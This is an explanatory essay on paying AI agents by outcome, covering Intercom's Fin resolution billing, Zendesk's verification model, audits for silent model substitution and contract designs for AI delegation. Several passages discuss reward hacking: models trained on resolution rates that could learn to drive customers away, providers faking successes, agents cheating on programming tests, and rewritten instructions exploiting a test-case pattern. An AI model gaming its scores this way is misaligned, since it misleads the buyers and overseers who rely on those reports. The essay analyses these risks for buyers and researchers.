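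*Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin*, a case study by Intercom's payment processor, Stripe, incorrectly states that Intercom charges only when a customer confirms that the answer worked. Under the rules on Intercom's help page, it also charges when the customer doesn't reply. By contrast, eBay's experiment with seller rankings treated a buyer's silence as a possible sign of a bad sale.

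When customers do reply, software has to interpret what they wrote. *Was that helpful?* (Ribeiro, 2025) describes how Intercom trained a small model to do this in place of a large one. In one conversation, Fin offered to transfer a customer with a locked card to a person, then asked whether that was what the customer was looking for. The customer answered "Yes please", which the large model classified as praise for Fin's answer and the small model correctly classified as a request for the person.

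Ribeiro then had a third model, Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, judge 5,000 exchanges. The small model had missed 23 percent of the replies that Claude considered negative. Claude also makes mistakes, and a missed complaint changes the bill only if the customer then gives up. Ribeiro acknowledges that Intercom can charge unfairly when its software mistakes a bad experience for a good one; the opposite mistake costs Intercom money.

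### A month's bill

Suppose a shop's customers start 1,000 conversations with Fin in a month. In 400, the customer confirms that the answer helped. In another 200, the customer stops replying after an answer, and half of these customers got what they needed. Fin hands the remaining 400 to the shop's staff.

Intercom bills the shop $594 for 600 resolutions at $0.99 each. Fin resolved only 500 conversations, so each true resolution cost about $1.19, and the true resolution rate was 50 percent instead of the reported 60. If a reply from staff would have cost $5, the shop still saved money. The $99 it paid for failures probably matters less than the 100 customers who gave up, because its staff never hear from them and they appear in its reports as successes.

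The shop might ask to pay only for confirmed resolutions. Its bill would fall to $396, but Intercom would earn nothing for the 100 silent customers Fin had helped. To earn the same revenue, Intercom would have to charge about $1.49 per confirmed resolution, and it would have more reason to make Fin press customers for confirmation.

Real conversations seem to end in silence more often than this. Fergal Reid, Intercom's chief AI officer, told the podcast Chain of Thought in February 2026 that confirmed resolutions are about 30 to 40 percent as common as silent ones. At that ratio, about 150 of the 600 billed resolutions would be confirmed and 450 silent. The cost of a true resolution then depends heavily on how many of the silent customers Fin helped.

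| Share of silent customers helped | Cost with 400 confirmed, 200 silent | Cost with 150 confirmed, 450 silent |
|---|---|---|
| All | $0.99 | $0.99 |
| Half | $1.19 | $1.58 |
| None | $1.49 | $3.96 |

### Charged for stepping in

*Fin's flawed assumed resolved & pricing design* (bosbeest, 2025), posted on Intercom's forum in January 2025, complains that Intercom charged a customer for conversations that the customer's own staff had to correct. The customer makes photo equipment for museums and theme parks, and when the equipment fails, the people running it have a queue of visitors waiting. Fin, Intercom's AI agent, often gave them several steps to try that were completely wrong, and the equipment maker's staff would step in with the right answer before anyone had asked for a person.

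Intercom counted these conversations as resolved by Fin because the customer had received an answer and had not asked for more help. The staff could have avoided the charge only by waiting while a stressed customer worked through the wrong steps. Intercom also charged the company when a server failed and many customers wrote in at once. Fin had no information about the cause, but the company paid about a dollar each time the staff replied to say they were fixing it.

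An Intercom support engineer recommended improving the company's documentation and Fin's instructions. This would have reduced wrong answers, but it did not address the charge, and nobody can document an outage in advance. In May a second engineer suggested putting up a banner and switching Fin off during outages. The engineer also agreed that stepping in at the right moment was good judgement that Intercom shouldn't penalise.

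On 21 May Intercom announced at a public event that it would no longer charge when an employee replied after Fin's answer, but it withdrew the promise within two weeks. In a second thread, *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, bosbeest (2025) pointed out that the promise had appeared on a huge slide beside the chief product officer. Intercom's staff apologised, said the announcement had misdescribed how billing worked, and said the company was considering changes to how it measured resolutions. The help page still includes the charge, except when Fin has said it does not know the answer.

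According to Bosbeest, Intercom said it has the rule because a dishonest buyer could otherwise interrupt every correct answer before the customer had time to confirm it. If an employee paid $20 an hour took 15 seconds to type "Anything else?", the buyer would spend about 8 cents to save 99. Intercom therefore can't simply drop the rule, but the rule makes honest buyers pay for Fin's mistakes. Another forum member suggested letting buyers step in free of charge and investigating only the accounts that did so unusually often.

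Intercom charges $0.99 when Fin hands over to a person at the end of a Procedure, a set of steps written by the buyer, but nothing when it hands over under the buyer's general rules. A buyer could therefore also lower its bill by moving the handover instruction from a Procedure to the general rules, which would make some of the same handovers free. Neither thread shows that buyers have done this, or that Intercom wrote its rules to overcharge.

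The disputed resolutions also raised Fin's reported resolution rate. Over four weeks, Fin took part in 40 of the company's conversations and marked 16 as resolved, a rate of 40 percent. Bosbeest read them and judged that Fin had not solved 9 of the 16, which leaves a rate of 17.5 percent. (The post gives 12.5 percent, which does not match its own count.) These figures come from one dissatisfied buyer with an unusual product, so they are weak evidence of Fin's average performance.

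### Training on the event that Intercom bills

Fin originally used models from OpenAI and later Anthropic. In March 2026 Intercom switched almost all of its English chat and email conversations to Apex, a model it had trained itself. VentureBeat reports that Intercom started from a publicly available model, which it would not name, and trained it by reinforcement learning based on real resolution outcomes. Intercom had earlier said its goal was a version of Fin that "learns from every successful resolution". Resolutions therefore both earn Intercom its fees and shape the model that writes Fin's later answers.

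The connection between Fin's billing and its training is fairly loose. In the podcast, recorded before Apex came out, Reid explained that Intercom trains a separate model to predict whether an answer resolved a customer's question. That prediction is one of several scores used in reinforcement learning. Others measure the answer's length and use of bullet points, and some come from other AI models acting as judges. The training happens offline, so Fin doesn't adjust itself to each day's bills. Intercom's *Announcing Fin Apex* does not explain how the training treats silent customers. If it counts them as successes, Apex could learn to give answers that make people leave.

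Intercom would gain from even a small rise in Fin's resolution rate. At the launch, Fin was resolving about 2 million conversations a week, or 67 percent on average, which implies a total of about 3 million a week. At list price, one more percentage point would bring in roughly $1.5 million a year.

In Intercom's tests, Apex resolved 73.1 percent of conversations, compared with 71.1 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. One large gaming company's resolution rate rose overnight from 68 to 75 percent. The average across all buyers was 23 percent when Fin launched. Fin's guide for buyers, *Resolution Rate vs. Deflection Rate*, now puts it at 76 percent.

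Much of this rise probably reflects better service. Reid attributed most of the improvement before Apex to the systems that find and rank the right help articles, which should benefit customers directly. But the resolution rate alone cannot confirm that service improved, because a model trained too hard on an imperfect reward can keep scoring higher while its answers get worse.

Intercom has shown that the rate can rise without better answers. In late 2024 it delayed some of Fin's replies by 5 to 20 seconds and left the rest alone. *Slower Feels Smarter?* (Tabacof, 2025) reports that the delays raised the resolution rate by up to 2 percentage points. Most of the increase was in assumed resolutions, which the researchers had expected because some people give up while they wait. But confirmed resolutions also rose, by about 0.4 points with the longer delays. Two follow-up experiments found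 similar results. Tabacof's best explanation is that people think a slow answer took more effort. In another test, confirmations fell slightly when customers were shown what Fin was doing as it worked.

Intercom could have earned more by slowing Fin down, but it made Fin faster. By March 2025, the typical wait before a reply began was 7 seconds, 60 percent below its peak. Tabacof writes that buyers would rather give their customers a good experience than gain slightly on the resolution rate. A vendor that wants to keep its buyers therefore has reasons not to chase every billable resolution, at least when buyers can notice the difference. Buyers can easily spot slow replies, but they are much less likely to notice a few more customers leaving without help.

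Reid said that Intercom tests every new model on live conversations to avoid building "a deflection machine", one that gets rid of customers without helping them. A new model should raise assumed resolutions without lowering confirmed ones, and the ratio of confirmed to assumed should stay about the same. These checks would catch a model that drove people away, but they would probably have missed the effect of the delays. If Fin started with 130 confirmed and 370 assumed resolutions per 1,000 conversations, and a delay added 4 confirmed and 16 assumed, the ratio would fall only from 0.351 to 0.347. Intercom found the effect only because it ran an experiment to look for it, and it now corrects its other tests for differences in speed.

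The best evidence against harmful drift is Fin's record on hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. According to VentureBeat, Apex hallucinates 65 percent less than Claude Sonnet 4.6, whereas it should hallucinate more if it had learned to satisfy customers with confident inventions. According to Fin, its successor, Apex 2.0, had 16.5 percent fewer hallucinations and 8.6 percent more confirmed resolutions than the first version. A related model for multi-step tasks had fewer hallucinations and more confirmed resolutions than Claude Sonnet 5.

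Intercom made all of these measurements itself. Counting hallucinations is the more useful check of the two, because a delay or a friendlier tone shouldn't affect the count. But it misses answers that are accurate but useless. Intercom has an incentive to let the resolution rate become a worse measure of real help, but that doesn't prove it has done so, and the published figures suggest it hasn't.

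### Customers who come back another way

The most direct test would be to count how many "resolved" customers contact the business again about the same problem. Intercom refunds the charge if a customer returns to the same conversation. If the customer phones, emails or opens a new chat, nothing connects the new request to the old one. There seems to be no independent study of how often this happens with AI agents paid by resolution, or of how many silent customers gave up.

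In August 2026, a forum user asked Intercom's buyers whether any of them had measured how often customers come back on a different channel. The user disclosed that they were considering selling a product to audit resolutions. The thread, *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel* (evidueMaker, 2026), ran until November without anyone giving a rate. One buyer with about 2,000 conversations a month had done a few audits, which typically found only a handful of cases where Fin recorded a resolution while the customer was still struggling. In most of those, Fin had given a good answer that the customer hadn't followed or hadn't liked.

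That is far better than the 9 out of 16 in bosbeest's count. The two buyers sell different things, and bosbeest's staff often stepped in, which is when the rule goes wrong. Neither audit used a random sample of buyers, so the typical rate could be anywhere between the two.

A contributor to the thread explained how a buyer could measure how many customers get in touch again after a conversation with Fin is counted as resolved. The buyer exports the resolved conversations, matches them by customer with its own phone and email records, and looks for new contacts within 72 hours and within a week. It then reads a sample of the new contacts, because some will be about something else.

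The rate at which customers with confirmed resolutions contact the shop again can serve as a baseline for silent customers. If 5 percent of the 400 confirmed customers do so within a week, mostly about new matters, the shop would expect 10 of its 200 silent customers to do the same. If 65 do, about 55 of the silent customers were probably not helped. The true number in the example is 100. The method gives a minimum because many people who don't get help never try again.

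Fin's guide for buyers recommends asking every vendor how many resolved conversations customers reopen within 24 hours, and calls this the best single sign of real resolution, but it doesn't give Fin's own figure. It also warns that a vendor whose AI grades its own work has a conflict of interest, especially when those grades determine what the vendor charges.

### Zendesk's second model

Zendesk bills for a conversation only if the customer hasn't asked for more help within 72 hours and a language model, after reading the conversation, judges that the AI agent dealt with the request satisfactorily. Zendesk calls these conversations verified resolutions. Those that fail the model's review are called contained resolutions and are free. Conversations that the AI agent started and a person finished are called assisted escalations and are also free.

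These categories date from May 2026. TNW reported them as a new limit on billing, but Zendesk (2026) told buyers they would "continue" to pay only for verified resolutions. The announcement did change Zendesk's advertised success rate, the automated resolution rate, which used to count only verified resolutions and now also counts contained ones.

Suppose the shop moves to Zendesk and has the same 1,000 conversations. The checking model passes all 400 confirmed ones. Among the silent customers, it passes 90 of the 100 who got help and 30 of the 100 who did not. The shop pays for 520 resolutions, including 30 false ones, compared with 100 false ones under Fin's rules. At $0.99 each, a true resolution would cost $1.03 instead of $1.19, although Zendesk's actual prices are higher. The shop's resolution rate would be 52 percent under the old formula but is 60 percent under the new one, the same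 as if nobody had checked the silent conversations. The verified rate is therefore a better measure of how well the agent works.

The check should work well when the transcript shows the failure, for example when a customer asks about a refund and the agent explains how to change a password. It can't detect failures that leave no trace in the text. An agent may tell a customer that a refund is on its way when the payment system has rejected it. The customer will be satisfied, and the conversation will pass the check. Simulated users had the same trouble with the broken booking tool, and the problem will matter more as agents do more than answer questions. Buyers can catch these cases by comparing the agent's promises with their own payment records.

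A second model can also share the first one's mistakes. Intercom trained its small model for reading replies on the large model's labels. The small model caught 91 percent of the negative replies when tested against those labels, but only 77 percent when tested against Claude's judgements. The first test partly measured how well it had copied the large model. Zendesk's checker could have a similar problem if Zendesk built or tuned it using the same judgements it used for the agent.

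TechRadar's *Stop thinking of agents as software* reported Zendesk's promise to verify every resolution "independently". The checker may be independent of the agent, but Zendesk runs both and earns more when the checker is lenient. If the checker counted 60 of the shop's 100 unhelped customers as resolved instead of 30, Zendesk would collect another $45 at $1.50 each. There is no sign that Zendesk has made its checker lenient. AIFind's *Zendesk Outcome AI* (2026) explains that buyers on the plans Zendesk announced in November 2026 pay no fee per employee and set a budget for outcomes, but Zendesk still evaluates each outcome.

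Buyers can check some of this work because Zendesk records the category on each support ticket. In the example, 120 of the verified resolutions came from silent customers, and a quarter of those were false. If the shop checked a random 40 of them, it should expect to find about 10 failures. It would have to ask the customers or look up their orders, since rereading the transcripts would miss the same failures the checker missed.

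## Buying AI services whose quality the buyer cannot see

Intercom's customers pay for resolved conversations, regardless of which model wrote the answers. Most other AI services charge a subscription or a price per token, a small piece of text that providers use as the unit for measuring a model's output. The buyer picks a model by name and sees the text that comes back, but cannot see what produced it.

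Suppose a provider charges $0.40 per task. Its good model costs $0.30 per task to run and succeeds on 90 percent of tasks, while a cheap model costs $0.05 and succeeds on 60 percent. The provider profits $0.10 per task if it uses the good model and $0.35 if it secretly uses the cheap one. Charging per token creates much the same incentive when both models write answers of similar length. The buyer cannot prove from one bad answer that the provider used the cheap model, because the good model also fails on one task in ten.

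Charging per token also gives providers a reason to inflate the count. The same word can be one token or several, and the buyer relies on the provider's count. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) proves that a pricing rule removes this incentive only if it charges for each token in proportion to its number of characters, which the buyer can count. But a price per character still rewards long answers and doesn't discourage providers from using cheap models.

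A provider can also run the right model with less computation. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Teaming Up with AI*, cite a drop in the performance of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, on complex tasks. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, attributed the drop to letting the model decide how long to think and setting its default effort to medium. Less thinking saves the provider money but also shortens the user's wait, so the company's motive is unclear.

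### What audits can detect

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models. They found 17 of them used in 187 academic papers, and tested 24 model connections sold by three of the services. Eleven of the 24 failed a fingerprint test, which compares a model's answers with those of known models, and three more differed substantially from the official version. On one set of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84 percent when bought from Google and about 37 percent through the resellers. The fingerprint test gives only probabilities, and the results don't show that the sellers meant to deceive anyone or that the other 14 services do the same.

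*Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten commercial gateways, which sell many companies' models through one account. It too found silent model substitutions, and also bills that did not match the announced prices.

Buyers have trouble detecting when a provider substitutes a quantised copy of the advertised model, one that stores the model's numbers less precisely to save memory. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested detection methods, often against such copies. Software that can usually tell different models apart by their writing did no better than guessing. A statistical comparison of answers could detect some quantised models, but failed when the copy handled only a fifth of the requests. Asking the model its name is useless, because the provider can tell it what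 to reply. Log probabilities, the model's own estimates of how likely each token was, are much more revealing, but many providers don't release them, and the buyer needs a trusted copy of the model for comparison.

A provider might also recognise test questions and send only those to the good model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) makes this harder by using ordinary questions and asking each one only once.

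More recent tests extract more information from the text alone. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) ask a model for random numbers or strings, because models differ in which ones they tend to produce. Their method, IRIS, also estimates what share of requests a substitute model handles. If the substitute handles a tenth of requests and half of its answers are ones the advertised model almost never gives, 5 percent of all answers reveal the substitute, and 60 queries have a 95 percent chance of producing at least one. If the substitute handles a twentieth of requests, the number of queries needed doubles to 120. When no answers are that distinctive, halving the share quadruples the number needed.

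The researchers simulated gateways with the answers of 17 models. When a substitute model handled 30 percent of requests, IRIS detected it 85 percent of the time using 80 queries, with false alarms in 1.7 percent of honest cases. Those rates cover only 218 of the 272 possible pairs of models. The other 54 pairs were too hard to tell apart, often because the models were closely related.

IRIS also distinguished 14 of 15 pairs of companies that were running the same model, because their quantisation and low-level software differed. A detected difference therefore doesn't prove that anyone served the wrong model. IRIS doesn't check whether a provider is running the right model with less reasoning. The researchers also cite work in which a weaker model learned to imitate another model's fingerprint.

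Secure hardware would let a buyer confirm which model the provider ran, because the chip runs the model in a sealed area and certifies its identity. In a test by Cai and colleagues, this reduced text output under heavy load by less than 3 percent. However, the provider has to install the hardware and agree to the checks.

### Paying only for success

A buyer who cannot identify the model can instead make the cheap one unprofitable. Suppose the buyer pays w for each success and nothing for a failure. The provider earns 0.9w − 0.30 per task with the good model and 0.6w − 0.05 with the cheap one. It prefers the good model if

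0.9w − 0.30 ≥ 0.6w − 0.05

0.3w ≥ 0.25

w ≥ 0.83

At $0.83 per success, the buyer pays an average of $0.75 per task for work that costs the provider $0.30. The provider keeps the $0.45 difference because it could earn that much with the cheap model and the buyer cannot fine it for failures.

Now suppose the buyer's checker records half of all failures as successes. The good model's recorded success rate rises from 90 to 95 percent, and the cheap model's from 60 to 80. The gap halves to 15 points, so the required price doubles to 0.25/0.15, or about $1.67. In general, if a share e of failures is recorded as successes, the required price is 0.25/(0.3(1 − e)).

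| Failures recorded as successes | Price per recorded success | Average payment per task | Value of a success that justifies the good model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.83 | $0.75 | $2.33 |
| 25% | $1.11 | $1.03 | $3.26 |
| 50% | $1.67 | $1.58 | $5.11 |
| 75% | $3.33 | $3.25 | $10.67 |

The last column compares the good model with the cheap one, which the buyer could get for $0.05 per task. If the buyer could see which model did the work, the good one would be worth buying once a success was worth $0.83. That threshold rises to $2.33 with an accurate checker and $5.11 with the lenient one. A noisy measure makes honest work more expensive, so some buyers will sensibly settle for worse work.

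A checker that is too strict costs the buyer less. If it wrongly records half of all successes as failures, the recorded rates are 45 and 30 percent, and the price again has to double to $1.67. But the provider collects that price half as often, so the average payment stays at $0.75.

### Why the best contract resembles a statistical test

Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen (2024) were the first to work out such contracts for AI-written text, in *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts*. The buyer scores each answer and must decide how much to pay for each score. They prove that the best payment rule multiplies a sum of money by the result of a statistical test of whether the good model wrote the answer.

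The test can wrongly pass the cheap model's work or wrongly fail the good model's. In the example with the accurate checker, the probabilities of these errors are 0.6 and 0.1, which add up to 0.7. If the good model costs at most b more than the alternatives, the maximum payment can be as low as b divided by one minus that sum, but no lower. Here b is $0.25, so the result is $0.25/0.3, or $0.83 as before.

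A buyer who cares about the average payment should pay only for excellent work, if the buyer can tell it from adequate work. Suppose the good model's work is excellent 40 percent of the time and adequate 50 percent, while the cheap model's is excellent 15 percent of the time and adequate 45 percent. If the buyer pays only for excellent work, the price is 0.25/0.25, or $1.00, but the average payment falls from $0.75 to $0.40. The average falls because adequate work is weak evidence of the good model, since the cheap one produces nearly as much of it. However, an honest provider then goes unpaid for most of its tasks.

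The proof assumes that both sides know how often each model earns each score, and that the provider maximises its expected profit. The buyer does not need to know the provider's exact costs, only an upper limit on the difference between them. In calculations based on benchmark results for three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 models, the average payment was about 15 percent higher when the buyer did not know the exact costs. The buyer also had to pay more to secure the good model on the easier of two sets of programming problems, because the models' pass rates were closer together on that set.

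### Paying for a closer look

A buyer with a poor checker can add a better one. In the example with the lenient checker, suppose a person can check for $0.20 whether a task really succeeded. The buyer has the person inspect only recorded successes and pays $0.83 for each one the person confirms. The average cost is $0.94 ($0.75 in payments and $0.19 in inspections), compared with $1.58 without inspections.

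Saig, Garbuz and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation*, study when to pay for such an inspection. They assume that the buyer knows how each model scores on both checks and that better models tend to score higher. A computer can find the best contract efficiently if there are only a few models, or if the two checks are independent and the buyer wants the most expensive model. In the second case, the buyer needs to pay for at most one combination of results. Without such conditions, even finding a roughly optimal contract can be intractable.

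A test of the idea used three OpenAI models answering general questions. The free check was whether an answer exceeded 250 characters, and the costly one was a human comparison with a reference model's answer. Under the best contract, the buyer inspected short answers, paid $0.47 for each one that won the comparison, and paid $0.03 for each long answer without inspecting it. Assuming a winning answer was worth $2, the buyer gained $1.00 per question, 14 percent more than under the best contract without this flexibility.

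In the example, the buyer could cut the average total further, to $0.77, by inspecting a random tenth of recorded successes and paying $8.33 for each confirmed one. Inspecting one in a hundred and paying $83.33 would be cheaper still. Saig and colleagues show that the buyer can always save more by making payments rarer and larger, so the model has no best contract, and no real provider would accept the payments it leads to. They restore a best contract by requiring that an inspection never raise the payment, or by assuming that the buyer cannot commit to an inspection rate. If an inspection could only cancel a payment in the example, checking half of the recorded successes would cost a total of $1.12 per task, more than checking every one.

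### When the buyer can leave at any time

Paying per success relies on the provider gaining from each further success. A buyer who needs one working answer and then leaves will pay for one success, whichever model produces it. In the example, the provider spends an average of $0.33 to produce that success with the good model and $0.08 with the cheap one, so no price per success makes the good model more profitable.

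The opposite arrangement, a bonus paid only if every task succeeds, does not work with a buyer who leaves after the first failure. Such a buyer never pays, so the provider might as well save money. In *Anytime Contracts for AI Services*, Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar (2026) look for a contract that works whatever rule the buyer uses to decide when to leave. They assume the provider chooses between two ways of serving the buyer, and that the buyer knows how often each succeeds.

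Their solution is for the buyer to pay a fixed sum at the end if the record is at least as likely under the good model as under the cheap one. In the example, each success multiplies the odds in favour of the cheap model by 0.6/0.9, or two-thirds, and each failure multiplies them by 0.4/0.1, or four. The buyer pays if the product of these factors is one or less, so a record with one failure needs at least four successes. The sum has to be large enough to outweigh the exit rule that tempts the provider most.

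Judging tasks together can save the buyer a lot of money. If both sides knew that the contract would last exactly ten tasks, the buyer could make a single payment of $3.28 only if eight or more succeeded. The buyer would then pay an average of $3.05 for the ten tasks, compared with $7.50 at $0.83 per success, because ten results provide much more information about the model than one.

But this bonus only stops the provider from using the cheap model for every task. The provider would earn more by using it for two of the ten, because the savings outweigh the slightly lower chance of a bonus. A bonus of $4.84 would remove the gain from any such mix chosen in advance, and the buyer would still pay only $4.50 on average. But if the provider can see the results as it goes, it can switch to the cheap model after the eighth success, much as job-training agencies adjusted to their yearly targets.

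Velasevic and his coauthors based their calculations on Anthropic models' results on 50 programming tasks. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on 61 percent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 50 percent, but Opus cost 3.4 times as much, so paying per success would fail to secure Opus if the buyer left after one success. A contract designed to stop a provider from substituting one cheaper alternative for a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 also deterred substituting any other Claude model on the leaderboard. The contract with the smallest bonus can leave an honest provider unpaid after bad luck. A more lenient test can limit that risk but requires a larger bonus.

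### Choosing the model and the effort

In *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, Sreenivas and Larson (2026) study a contract in which the provider chooses a model and how many tokens to use, and the buyer pays a share α of the value of the work. Quality after x tokens is M(1 − e^(−kx)), so it rises quickly at first and then levels off towards M, the model's maximum quality. They assume that both sides know the models' costs and the value of the task, and that the buyer can measure quality for free.

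For each model there is a minimum share, τ, below which even the first token isn't worth its cost to the provider. At a share α above τ, the provider spends ln(α/τ)/k tokens. If only one model is available, the buyer does best by paying a share of √τ. When τ = 0.04, the buyer pays 20 percent and quality reaches 80 percent of M. A provider that kept the whole value would use twice as many tokens and reach 96 percent. The buyer accepts the lower quality because a larger share would cost more than the improvement is worth.

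A provider with two models usually switches to the better one once its share passes a threshold. Sreenivas and Larson fitted their curves to small open models answering maths and general-knowledge questions, then let a learning algorithm choose the model and token budget by trial and error. For two sizes of Llama on maths, the predicted threshold was 37 percent, and the algorithm switched at 41 percent. In one pairing, the algorithm chose, at every share, the model with the higher price per token because that model needed fewer tokens to reach an answer.

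### If the provider can influence the score

All of these contracts depend on the provider being able to change the score only by changing the work. In the noisy example, the checker's mistakes were random, and the buyer could make up for them by paying more. Paying more does not solve the problem if the provider can cause the mistakes.

If the provider can make any failure look like a success for f dollars, and f is below the price w, it will fake every failure. Per task, it then earns w − 0.30 − 0.1f with the good model and w − 0.05 − 0.4f with the cheap one. The price cancels out of the comparison, so the provider uses the good model only if 0.3f is at least 0.25. If a fake costs less than $0.83, no price per recorded success will get the provider to use the good model.

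The theorem of Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen still holds in a limited form. It allows any number of alternatives, so the buyer can include a cheap model with faked results among them. But the buyer must know how that alternative would score, and if it scores the same as the good model, no contract can separate the two. AI agents that cheat on programming tests suggest that buyers will often not know all the alternatives.

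An adaptive contract can still work when the first check is manipulated if the inspection is sound and covers every case that earns a large payment, but the incentives need to be recalculated. In the OpenAI experiment, the cheapest of the three models tended to write longer answers than the best one, which helped the contract to separate them. A provider could remove that difference by telling the cheapest model to write shorter answers. Bad answers would still fail the human comparison, but the $0.47 payment might no longer be enough to make the best model worth using for the provider.

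Under an anytime contract, more data makes the problem worse, because every faked success adds to the evidence for the good model. The contract still protects honest providers, because that protection depends only on how their own work scores. In Sreenivas and Larson's model, a provider would spend money on raising the score instead of on tokens whenever that was cheaper, as in the multitask model. Pricing by the character is unaffected because it doesn't use a quality score. Secure hardware is also unaffected, but it certifies only which model ran, not the quality of the answer.

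### Do AI agents respond to pay?

Most of these contracts can work as long as the seller responds to money, because the seller decides which model to run. It is harder to say whether an AI agent that itself decides how much work to do will respond to money. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen argue that it is reasonable to model such an agent as maximising its payment minus its costs, because its developer probably has that aim and may pass it on through training. They accept that it is less clear how AI agents respond to money than how people do, and that the response depends on how developers trained them.

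The learning algorithm in Sreenivas and Larson's experiment responded to payments because it learned from them. When they instead asked a strong language model to choose a model and a token budget, it mostly chose the right model but not the right budget.

*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) tested five leading models more directly. An agent could answer its own question for a reward, or pay to find out which of another agent's options was dangerous so it could send a warning. Malenfant varied the cost of looking (k) and the agent's share of the team's reward for success. An agent that cared only about its own reward would look when its share exceeded 0.35 + k.

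OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol followed this rule closely, never looking when its share was just below the threshold and always looking when it was just above. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra also switched close to the predicted point. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 looked more often when its share was higher, but had no clear switching point. Anthropic's Fable 5 barely responded to changes in its share and looked in 97.9 percent of the decisions where looking reduced its reward. It understood the payoffs perfectly, and in its stated reasons it sometimes put the other agent's safety first.

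Fable 5 did respond to costs in a fuller version of the game, where the other agent also made its own choices. It looked 56 percent of the time when looking was free and 6 percent when looking cost 0.15. A buyer therefore cannot assume that a model that ignores pay in one setting will ignore it in another. The rewards were only points described in a prompt, so the experiment tests whether models follow stated incentives, not whether money motivates them.

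Malenfant also let software rewrite the agents' instructions to raise their score. With Muse Spark, the team's success rate rose from 22 to 100 percent, while the share of agents that looked fell from 51 percent to 0.3 percent. The new instructions relied on a pattern in the test cases, where the most attractive option was always the dangerous one. Success fell to 12.5 percent when Malenfant removed the pattern, and to zero when the least attractive option became the dangerous one. A buyer who paid for team success would have paid in full for instructions that worked only on the original cases.

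Malenfant's remedy, CREDIT, replays each training case with a different option made dangerous. It rewards agents for looking only when the information improves the result. Agents trained this way kept looking in all three versions of the game. Muse Spark and Opus 4.8 also made full use of the warnings, but the smaller open models often failed to act on them.
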